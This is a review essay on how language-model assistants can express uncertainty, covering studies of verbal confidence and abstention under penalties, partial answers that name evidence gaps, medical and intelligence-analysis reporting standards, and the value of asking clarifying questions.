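In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested whether models hedge when they are unsure. They estimated a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the other answers agreed with the original. A language model rated how decisive the wording was. A response was faithful if its decisiveness matched the confidence estimate, so missing and unnecessary hedges both counted against it.

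Without special instructions, the Gemini and GPT models of the time answered factual questions decisively, even when they gave contradictory answers across repeated attempts at the same question. When prompted to express uncertainty, they hedged, but the hedges were only loosely related to their confidence.

Faithfulness in this sense differs from calibration. A model that firmly answers "15 milliliters" every time is faithful to its own confidence even if the correct answer is 20. But a model whose wording doesn't reflect its confidence is unlikely to give readers useful hedges, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

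Liu, Yona and colleagues tested more models, tasks and prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025) and found that models still largely failed to match their wording to their uncertainty. Ordinary prompts helped only a little, and some existing methods for improving factual calibration made the wording less faithful. Prompts based on research into how people monitor their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%. This suggests the models had more information about their own uncertainty than their usual wording conveyed.

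Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids some of the problems with wording. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence models stated when asked was often better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their own words during generation. The paper's own experiment examined what models do with such numbers.

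### Stated doubt and actual decisions

In Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, each prompt sets out the marking scheme from Kalai and colleagues' preprint and states the penalty for a wrong answer. The model must also give a numerical confidence level. Only the penalty in the prompt varies, from 0 to 100.

With a penalty of *L*, the break-even confidence is *L*/(1 + *L*), or about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. Wang and colleagues never told the models these thresholds, because they wanted to see whether the models would become more cautious on their own as the penalty for mistakes rose.

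The ten models all date from 2025, and many are the smaller versions of their families, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They answered questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and GSM8K (grade-school math). One model call produced the answer, another extracted the decision and the confidence from it, and GPT-4o-mini judged free-form answers against the correct ones.

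The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Their stated confidence rightly changed little, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being wrong, but they should have answered fewer questions as the penalty rose.

To measure how bad these decisions were, Wang and colleagues compared each one with the decision implied by the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident and the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is 9. The threshold is 0.9, so the model should abstain and score 0. If it answers, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2. Wang and colleagues divide such losses by 1 + *L* to make different penalties comparable. Here the result is 0.2, which is the difference between the threshold and the model's confidence.

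They also calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had released the model's answer only when the stated confidence reached the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are also divided by 1 + *L*.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the program's decisions |
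|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case. On average it put its chance of being right at about one in two, but it still answered under penalties that called for at least 91% confidence. Letting the program decide whether to answer would have removed nearly all of its losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions fit its stated confidence more often, 62% of the time, but a model that answers nearly everything can achieve this by reporting near certainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had the worst score of the five models under the program.

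A second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough to answer. This made almost no difference, so reminding the models that they could abstain was apparently not enough.

These results support marking uncertainty in one way. The program takes the model's stated confidence and applies a threshold that suits the stakes, as a careful reader would. For all ten models, this worked better than letting the model decide when to answer, on both Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. If models are bad at deciding when to answer, that is a good reason to have them report their confidence and let someone else decide.

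But every score in the last column is below zero, as are the other five models' scores. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, a reader who trusted the stated confidence would have done worse than one who never used the answers. The reason is the calibration error, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know they are uncertain but fail to act on it. That is too generous on this benchmark, where a model with an average confidence of 0.89 got most of its answers wrong.

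Their conclusion fits the GPQA Diamond results better. Averaged over all penalties, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.06 and GPT-5-nano had one of 0.09. The program raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.16 to 0.26, and nine of the ten models scored above zero with it. So stated confidence was a reasonable guide on hard questions within the models' range, but a poor one on questions mostly beyond it. A reader often can't tell which kind of question they have asked.

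The larger models in Kalai and colleagues' February 2026 test responded somewhat more to the stakes. The difference could come from the models, the questions, or the wording of the instructions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not reflect a model's hidden confidence, which might better fit its decision to answer. But this explains little at a penalty of 100, where answering makes sense only if the hidden confidence is above 99%, because the models were usually wrong on the exam.

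### The objection that a hedge doesn't cancel a claim

If the assistant says "I think it's 20 milliliters", the parent may remember the number and forget the "I think", or text "it's 20" to whoever is giving the dose. Mohammadi's scoring rules account for this by counting a hedged guess as a claim. An assistant could also look helpful and avoid blame by guessing at everything and adding "probably" each time.

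OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer, and in the MD5 example "I believe" doesn't excuse a made-up string. The Brier score also penalizes hedged wrong answers. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at a stated confidence of 95% and 0.49 at 70%, so the hedge roughly halves it.

Defenders of hedging can reply that the objection judges each answer by the wrong standard. One wrong answer doesn't show that "I'm 70% sure it's 20" was a false claim, just as one dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was false. The fair test is whether about 70% of the answers given with that confidence are right. An assistant that attaches "probably" to every guess would fail this test, because its guesses would be right much less often than "probably" implies.

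The reply works for an assistant that keeps a record over thousands of answers, but it is less comforting to the parent, who asks once and never sees the record. The assistant needs to tell the parent what to do about the doubt. "Probably 20 milliliters, but it could be 15, so use a marked syringe for medicine" is harder to reduce to "it's 20" than "I think it's 20" is, because it includes the alternative and the remedy.

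A hedged guess is least defensible when there is hardly any evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who sends a photo of a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. It marks "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation, even though "it looks like" is a hedge of sorts, and prefers that the model ask for the name of the medication. If the label does narrow the choice to two drugs, a calibrated "50%" is honest, but an answer that names only one still leaves out the other drug the assistant knows is possible.

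## The case for answering the supported part and naming the gap

Evidence that fails to settle a question usually settles part of it, or a less exact version of it. On this view, the assistant should state what the evidence does settle and then say what is missing. For the blurred label, it would answer, "This is one of two drugs, A or B. I can't read enough of the name to tell which." That answer contains no guesses, so it needs no hedge that the reader might overlook. It also tells the reader what the photo shows about the drug's name, which a bare refusal would not.

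### Saying enough without saying too much

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes rules, or maxims, that people in conversation generally expect each other to follow. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires (Quantity), and they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality). Someone with partial evidence can't satisfy both maxims, because a full answer violates Quality and silence violates Quantity.

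In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France. One would like to visit a friend if the detour isn't too long, and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The person asking wanted a more specific answer, but assumes the other is trying to help and so concludes that they don't know which town. Grice calls this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

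The vague reply may be all the traveler needs. If they're touring Normandy, they can drop the visit, but if they're driving to Marseille, they still need to find out the town. Grice remarks that people often give information, as they give money, without knowing what the recipient will use it for. That is a good reason to give a partial answer when the full one isn't available.

Grice's traveler can work out what is missing because a question about where someone lives has an obvious full answer, but an assistant's reader often can't. For example, someone might ask which medicines clash with a new prescription, and the assistant might find two in a leaflet with a missing page. The reader can't know about the missing page unless the assistant mentions it, so on this view the assistant should name the gap as well as answer what it can.

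### Ways to answer in part

When a question has several parts, the assistant can list them, look for material that supports each one, and answer only the supported parts. It might tell the student asking about admissions, "Your degree qualifies, and most programmes require an English score of 6.5. The material doesn't cover whether a 70% average is enough."

Splitting a question into parts changes which answers pass a confidence threshold. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure about the degree, 95% sure about the English score and 40% sure about the grade average, and that the three are independent. The chance of getting all three right is 37%, so a 75% threshold for the whole question would block the entire answer. Applying the same threshold to each part would let the assistant answer the first two. But two independent answers at 80% each would also pass, even though the chance that both are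 right is 64%. If the student is about to pay a fee that depends on both, the assistant should apply the threshold to the chance that both are right.

The assistant can also give a less specific answer. A broad claim is always at least as probable as any narrower claim it covers. Someone might be 50% sure that a friend lives in Marseille, 85% sure of Provence, 97% sure of the South of France, and certain of France. With a threshold of 0.95, "the South of France" is the most specific answer that passes. "France" also passes but is less informative. Likewise, if a source shows only that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, which is a family of diseases, the assistant should name the family and add that the source doesn't identify a specific disease. Models may name a specific one anyway, without support from the source.

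A conditional answer works when the user has the missing fact. If someone asks which country Ali lives in and the context mentions only "Paris", the assistant can reply, "France, if that's the Paris in France, or the United States, if it's the one in Texas." Conditional answers quickly get unwieldy, since three unresolved yes-or-no facts produce eight combinations. The assistant should include a condition only if it changes the answer and the user can check it.

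For quantities, the assistant can give a range. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) describes a review of what happens when hospitals waive the fees for cataract surgery. The best estimate was that 1.94 times as many people had the operation, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.31. A hospital with room for four times as many patients could plan on that basis, but one with room for only twice as many would need a better estimate. Even the first hospital should be careful because, as Santesso and colleagues point out, a confidence interval doesn't account for biased studies or for studies of somewhat different patients.

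### How doctors report insufficient evidence

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel that advises doctors on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms. According to the USPSTF procedure manual, grades A to C mean that doctors should offer a service to all eligible patients or to selected ones, and grade D means that they should discourage it. If the evidence is missing, poor or conflicting, and the panel can't weigh the benefits against the harms, it issues an "I statement", where "I" stands for insufficient.

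Doctors disliked the early I statements, which offered little more than a finding that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against a service. Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues report in *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2009) that some doctors called them "useless" or even "worse than useless". Doctors in focus groups asked what they should do with the patients in front of them.

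At a workshop in 2005, the panel considered saying in each I statement whether it leaned for or against the service. It decided not to, because doctors might then routinely offer services without even moderate certainty that they did more good than harm. Instead, it began reporting four kinds of information it did have: how much suffering the service might prevent, how much harm it might do, how much money and time it would take, and whether doctors already commonly offered it.

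Two examples in Petitti and colleagues' article show why it helps to state what is known along with what is missing. At the time, the panel judged the evidence insufficient both for screening smokers for lung cancer with CT scans and for checking teenagers' blood pressure. Reporting only "insufficient evidence" would make the two look alike. But the scans often flagged lesions that weren't cancer, which could lead to invasive follow-up procedures. A blood pressure check takes little effort at a visit where the doctor is already measuring height and weight, and a high reading might prompt a better diet. Given this information, a doctor could reasonably skip the scan but still check blood pressure.

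The panel also splits questions by group. In 2020, it gave screening for unhealthy drug use a B for adults and an I for adolescents, as the National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) records. A single verdict for everyone would have either hidden what was known about adults or overstated what was known about adolescents. (These are the panel's published methods, and they may change. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) notes that by September 2026 the panel hadn't met for a year.)

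GRADE, another system for judging medical evidence, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for lowering a rating: possible bias in the studies, conflicting results, imprecise results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, and unfavorable studies that may have gone unpublished. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so a treatment can have high-certainty evidence on pain and low-certainty evidence on survival.

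Santesso and colleagues provide standard wording that separates the size of an effect from the certainty about it. If a treatment seems to reduce falls moderately, a reviewer writes that it "reduces", "probably reduces" or "may reduce" falls, depending on the certainty. If the certainty is very low, the reviewer can write that the evidence is very uncertain. A large effect with weak evidence is described as "may result in a large reduction", because without the "may" readers would take the large effect as established.

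Petitti and colleagues observe that GRADE has no equivalent of the I statement, because it always ends in a weak or strong recommendation for or against. They suggest this is because a sick patient and their doctor have to choose something, while a healthy person loses little if the doctor doesn't offer an unproven test. The same distinction helps with assistants. If a child has already swallowed the tablets and the assistant can only narrow them down to one of two drugs, it should also say which drug it thinks is more likely and what to do now. It doesn't need to do this if the user can wait until morning.

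### How intelligence analysts report gaps

US intelligence agencies adopted their rules on expressing uncertainty after a serious failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used terms of confidence without explaining them. After that estimate and the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. A 2007 directive, ICD 203, put this requirement into practice.

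The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the agencies. The version of the directive in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to put the main message first, keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain what causes the uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge. Where appropriate, they should also say what new information would change their judgment. For the pill bottle, an answer along these lines might be:

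"Assuming the bottle holds one of the six drugs you listed, it is drug A or drug B. I can read only the last few letters of the label, and both names end that way. The marking stamped on the tablets should show which one it is."

Each sentence serves a different purpose. The third is easy to forget, but it matters because a partial answer can rest on an assumption, just as a full one can. If a visitor left the bottle behind, the household's list of six doesn't help, and "A or B" may be wrong.

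The directive also defines words such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%), which addresses the complaint that "I think" could mean almost anything. And it instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An assistant could always avoid being wrong by giving a vague enough answer, such as calling the contents of the bottle "some kind of medicine", but that answer would be no use to anyone.

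In these precedents, professions with a lot at stake settled on partial answers after simpler approaches caused problems. The precedents are weaker evidence about ordinary users, who have no training in what an I statement or a "moderate certainty" rating means.

### A test with three-part questions

Mohammadi built a small test in November 2026 to see whether models give this kind of answer. Its five scenarios cover UK immigration, international education and software tools, and each has a three-part question. The model receives the question with one of six short packages of reference material: one for each part alone, one for parts one and two, one for parts one and three, and one for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and leaves out 40.

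Mohammadi tried to write gaps that would be tempting to fill. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One package includes the facts that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. It is natural to conclude from this that the whole family gets free care.

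The two models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and well behind the best models of late 2026. Each answered every case five times, under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that this was its reference material. The other prompt added a sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say if any part of the question wasn't covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each part of each response. Mohammadi later repeated the judging with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

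The table gives the share of uncovered parts where the model made an unsupported claim, and the share of covered parts where it answered from the material but also made an unsupported claim.

| Measure and judge | Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | Haiku 4.5, added sentence | Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on an uncovered part, judged by Haiku | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
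| Claim on an uncovered part, judged by Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Claim added to a covered part, judged by Haiku | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Claim added to a covered part, judged by Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

With the basic prompt, both models filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly stopped this. In the admissions scenario, the rate of filling gaps fell from 0.50 to zero for Haiku and from 0.85 to zero for Llama. The added sentence also made Llama slightly more likely to leave out parts that the material covered. It failed to answer 7% of them, up from 1%. Haiku answered every covered part with either prompt.

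The basic prompt didn't ask the models to hold back, so the high rates under it don't show that they couldn't. A student might welcome a general remark about grade averages if the assistant made clear that it didn't come from the university's material. Mohammadi's rules would still count the remark as an unsupported claim. That makes sense for an admissions office, which is responsible for what its assistant tells people, but less sense for a general assistant, where labeling the remark as background knowledge may be enough.

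In this small pilot, Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases and all the reference material, and tested only two models. Haiku's zero failures come from about 200 judgments, but these are of repeated answers to only 40 distinct gaps. Even 40 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 7%. Still, the effect of the added sentence is so large under both judges that it is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

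### Making the source stronger than it is

With the added sentence, most of the models' remaining errors were in the parts they were supposed to answer. The models rarely invented facts, but they often overstated the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No". A requirement for a lawful basis, "such as consent or a contract", became a need for explicit consent. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

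The last of these could hurt the student. Someone with a 6.0 might give up on a programme that would have taken them, and someone with a 6.5 might apply to one that requires a 7. The error is also hard to catch, because a reader who checks the source will find the number there and may not notice the missing "most".

People also make firm claims from insufficient evidence. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of health research, and found 139 cases where the review authors stressed a meaningful difference in a result that wasn't statistically significant. They used qualifying words in about two-thirds of these cases, but in 26.6% they flatly claimed that one treatment was better or more harmful than another.

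Judges also struggle with strengthened answers. Mohammadi labeled three samples of 30 parts each by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first sample, before the scoring rules had a category for added claims, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts (Cohen's kappa 0.89, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After he added the category, they agreed on only 18 parts of a new sample (kappa 0.45). Five of the twelve disagreements were his own mistakes. With clearer rules and a third sample, he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts (kappa 0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 (kappa 0.61). Both he and the judges could easily tell whether a response had answered a part, but they had trouble telling whether it had slightly overstated the answer.

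Replacing the judge also changed how the two models compared. With the basic prompt and Haiku as judge, Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%. With Sonnet as judge, the same responses scored 30% and 32%, too close to tell which model did better. Haiku may have been lenient toward its own answers, but it was lenient toward Llama's too, and both judges come from the same company. The rate of strengthening is therefore uncertain, though Sonnet's figures of 17% and 19% are probably closer to the truth than Haiku's 2% and 8%, because Mohammadi's own labels showed that Haiku missed such cases.

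Many scoring schemes give no credit for a good partial answer. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common automatic measure of how well a response sticks to its source, on 20 of his hand-labeled responses. All 20 lost marks, including five he had judged clean, partly because RAGAS treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. The grading instructions for one set of questions in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) give no credit for a broader place or category, or for a list of alternatives without a clear choice, so "somewhere in the South of France" would score zero, just as the wrong town would. The only exception is for dates, where a decade can count as correct but a century can't.

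Wen and colleagues leave more room for partial answers by treating refusal as a number from 0 (a full answer) to 1 (a full refusal). They note that some systems then use a threshold to round every value in between to 0 or 1. Even without the threshold, a single number can't show which part of the student's question went unanswered.

### True answers that mislead

A partial answer can contain only true statements and still leave the reader with a false belief. Grice describes a teacher who writes a reference for a former student applying for a job in philosophy, and states only that the student's English is excellent and that they attended tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, since the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it.

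If the same two sentences came from an administrator who had seen only the student's language certificate and attendance record, the conclusion would be groundless. An assistant working from a few passages is in the administrator's position, but readers may well treat it like the teacher because it usually seems to know so much.

The visa scenario carries the same risk. "You must pay the surcharge, and your family have the same entitlement as you" follows the material exactly, but many applicants would take it to mean that treatment is free. Mohammadi's scoring doesn't catch this, because it counts silence about an uncovered part as correct withholding, just as it does "I don't know". His low rates therefore show that the models stopped making claims about the gaps, but not how often they pointed the gaps out.

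Grice's theory also suggests the remedy, since a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. "The material doesn't cover whether treatment is then free" is enough to block the inference. The strongest reason for the assistant to name the gap as well as answer the supported part is that answering without naming the gap may do more harm than refusing.

The way an assistant states the gap can also mislead. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (*The Journal of Family Practice*, 2023) reminds doctors that an I statement, which means the evidence is insufficient, isn't a recommendation against the service. Taking a gap as reassurance is at least as dangerous. "I found no evidence that this drug interacts with alcohol" sounds like permission to drink, even if the assistant looked only at a leaflet that never mentions alcohol. "The leaflet doesn't mention alcohol, so I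 can't tell you whether it's safe" is better because the user learns where the assistant looked and what remains unknown.

### How many gaps to name

Almost any answer leaves something out. The admissions material may also omit deadlines, the rules for applicants who took the English test three years ago, and whether the rules will change next year. An assistant that listed every such gap would make the two useful answers harder to find.

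Grice has a maxim against saying more than the exchange requires, though he wasn't sure the maxim was needed. He noted that extra information can confuse listeners or make them look for a point that isn't there, and that a speaker who gives too many assurances can seem less certain. Santesso and colleagues found a similar problem when they surveyed people who write and read medical reviews. Between 45% and 50% rejected two of the three proposed wordings for a small and possibly unimportant effect, and some commented that so many qualifying words could be confusing. Santesso and colleagues dropped the wordings that used several qualifiers to describe an effect's importance.

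A sensible rule is to name a gap only if filling it could change what the user does. The assistant should tell the student that the material doesn't cover grade averages, because the student asked about them and might be ineligible with a 70% average. If the student is applying now, the assistant needn't mention that the rules could change in a future year. Similarly, under the USPSTF manual, a panel that has graded a service for the whole population tries not to issue a separate I statement for a subgroup unless there is a strong reason to think that the subgroup differs.

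The rule again requires the assistant to guess what the user will do with the answer, though the question gives some indication. An assistant can always say what part of the question the evidence doesn't answer. That adds a sentence or two, and the assistant can mention other gaps only when the stakes are high.

Usefulness is a bigger problem than length, because sometimes the missing part is the one that matters. The student can't decide whether to apply knowing only that they meet two of the three entry requirements, and nobody can decide whether to take two tablets tonight knowing only that the bottle holds one of two drugs. In these cases, the most useful part of the answer is the description of what is missing, because the user then knows to ask the admissions office about grades or to check what is stamped on a tablet.

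## The case for getting more evidence first

A partial answer leaves the user to find the missing information. Another view is that the assistant should often find it before answering, by asking the user or by searching. For example, someone holding the pill bottle can read out the marking on a tablet in a few seconds, and the assistant can then name the drug. On this view, the assistant partly controls how much evidence it has, and must judge whether getting more is worth the effort.

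### Why free evidence is worth having

Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence, and asked why weight should matter to someone making a decision. He considered whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one with more evidence behind it, and found the question "highly perplexing".

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that if new evidence takes no resources to get, looking at it before choosing has at least as high an expected value as choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof step by step. Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

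The bottle example illustrates the proof. Suppose the drug is equally likely to be A or B, and the marking will show which. Naming the right drug is worth 1, naming the wrong one is worth −4, and staying silent is worth 0. Each of the two middle columns gives the value of a response if the marking shows that drug, multiplied by the 1/2 chance that it does.

| Response | Marking shows A | Marking shows B | Total |
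|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Name B | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without looking, the assistant has to pick one row and accept both of its entries, so the best it can do is stay silent, for a total of 0. After looking, it can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 1. In general,

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

where *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for response *j* and result *k*. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in any single row.

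The two sides are equal when the same response is best whatever the evidence turns out to be, so evidence is worth something only if it could change the response. A batch number that the assistant can't look up would add to its information about the bottle, but the assistant would still have to stay silent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes systems that ask whichever question should reduce their uncertainty most, because the answer may have no bearing on the task.

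Good's result has two important conditions. Getting the evidence must take almost no time, money or effort, and whoever receives it must update their probabilities correctly and then choose the response with the highest expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that a chance is between 30% and 60%. A language model can also fail the second condition by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it finds.

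### Adding a price

Questions take up the user's time. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 but ensures that the assistant can answer correctly. Asking is then worth 0.9, however confident the assistant was beforehand. The table compares asking with the alternatives in two cases.

| Response | 60% confidence, wrong answer costs 4 | 95% confidence, wrong answer costs 0.5 |
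|---|---|---|
| Guess | −1 | 0.925 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the expected value of guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4, or −1, so asking is much better. In the second case, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.925, so the assistant should guess.

If *p* is the assistant's confidence, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the question, guessing beats asking when

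*p* > 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the assistant needs more than 98% confidence to answer without asking a question first, but only 80% to guess rather than stay silent. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore ask if it can and otherwise answer.

Withholding isn't the best choice in either case. When a question would settle the matter and a right answer is worth more than the trouble of asking, asking is always better than withholding. This seriously challenges the case for withholding, which mostly compares answering with saying "I don't know" and leaves out asking.

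The user may not know the answer to the question, though. If the user has a 50% chance of being able to read the marking, asking in the first case is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.4, since the assistant will stay silent if the user can't help. That is still better than not asking. If the chance is below 10%, the expected value of asking is negative, and the assistant should withhold the answer without asking.

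Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this kind of calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then drafts questions, predicts the likely replies, and estimates how much each reply would improve its best response. A question's net value is the average improvement minus a penalty for asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

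Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks with different stakes. For example, identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients was worth 10. In 18 of 20 conditions, the calculation did at least as well as the best rival method, even though they had tuned the rivals by hand. But they set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question themselves, whereas an assistant in an ordinary conversation has to estimate both.

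Models can respond to hints about how valuable a user's time is. *LHAW* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask questions of users whose time was more or less valuable. The model was more selective with an executive than with a supervisor, and each question brought a larger gain (0.13% against 0.09%), but it reached fewer of the tasks' checkpoints (56% against 64.9%).

### Asking or assuming

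The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. OpenAI wants the model to first try to find the missing information in the conversation, the user's files or the web. If it is still uncertain, it should ask only when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Otherwise, it should attempt the task and say what information would improve the result.

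If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Replying only "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" is a violation. But if a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team. It may guess San Francisco only if it remembers that the user is a fan of that team.

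These two examples probably differ in the chance of guessing right, though they look inconsistent because a wrong guess does little harm in either. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and has more colleges, but none of the three Giants teams is an obvious first guess.

OpenAI is stricter when a mistake is hard to undo, such as sending an ex a message meant for the user's spouse. In the case of the blurry pill bottle, it wants the model to ask for the drug's name, and it counts both a guess and a bare "I can't answer that" as violations.

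The most obvious objection to asking questions is that needless ones waste people's time, and attempting the task by default addresses this. Being asked a question may also affect how closely people check the answer that follows. A guess can get the same information as a question, because a user who gets an answer about the wrong Rochester will say so. Suppose a correct first answer is worth 1, and needing a correction before the right answer lowers the value by 0.15. With 60% confidence, guessing first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, compared with 0.9 for asking.

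Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and being corrected. When corrections took little effort, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing. In a household planning test where the assistant had to discover the user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and were worse at judging when a question would help.

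Language models played the users in these tests, each with a specific goal. Real users can correct a guess only if they notice that it is wrong. Someone who wanted colleges in Minnesota will notice a list from New York, but someone who can't identify a tablet can't tell that the assistant has named the wrong drug. Guessing first is therefore a good policy when a request is unclear, but not when the assistant is missing facts, at least when the stakes are high.

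### Where the doubt comes from

How the assistant should get more evidence depends on why it is unsure. If the request is unclear, it should ask the user what they meant. If the request is clear but the assistant lacks a fact, it should search. If neither would help, as with who will be president of the United States in 2075, it should abstain. In the pill bottle example, the request is clear, but the assistant should still ask, because the user can check the bottle for the missing fact, which isn't on the web.

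Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. Some have no single answer because they are ambiguous or leave out essential information, which Ren and colleagues call data uncertainty. The rest, such as olympiad math problems and questions that normally require several searches, have a definite answer but are very hard without tools. If a model can't answer one of these, the cause is model uncertainty.

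The 18 models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) had no tools. Each had to answer or name the kind of uncertainty that prevented an answer. Ren and colleagues scored each kind with F1, which combines how many of the relevant cases the model caught with how often it was right when it used that label. For model uncertainty, the relevant cases are the answerable questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages.

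| Model | Facts: data uncertainty | Facts: model uncertainty | Math: data uncertainty | Math: model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

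Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions (data uncertainty) but much worse at recognizing their own limits (model uncertainty). The first claim is too generous. Because the scoring gives both groups equal weight, a model that called every question flawed would catch all the flawed ones and be right half the time, for an F1 of 66.7. On the math questions, nine of the 18 models scored below that for data uncertainty, and on the factual questions, most scored only slightly above it. The second claim is better supported for factual questions, where only Claude Sonnet 4 beat 66.7 for model uncertainty.

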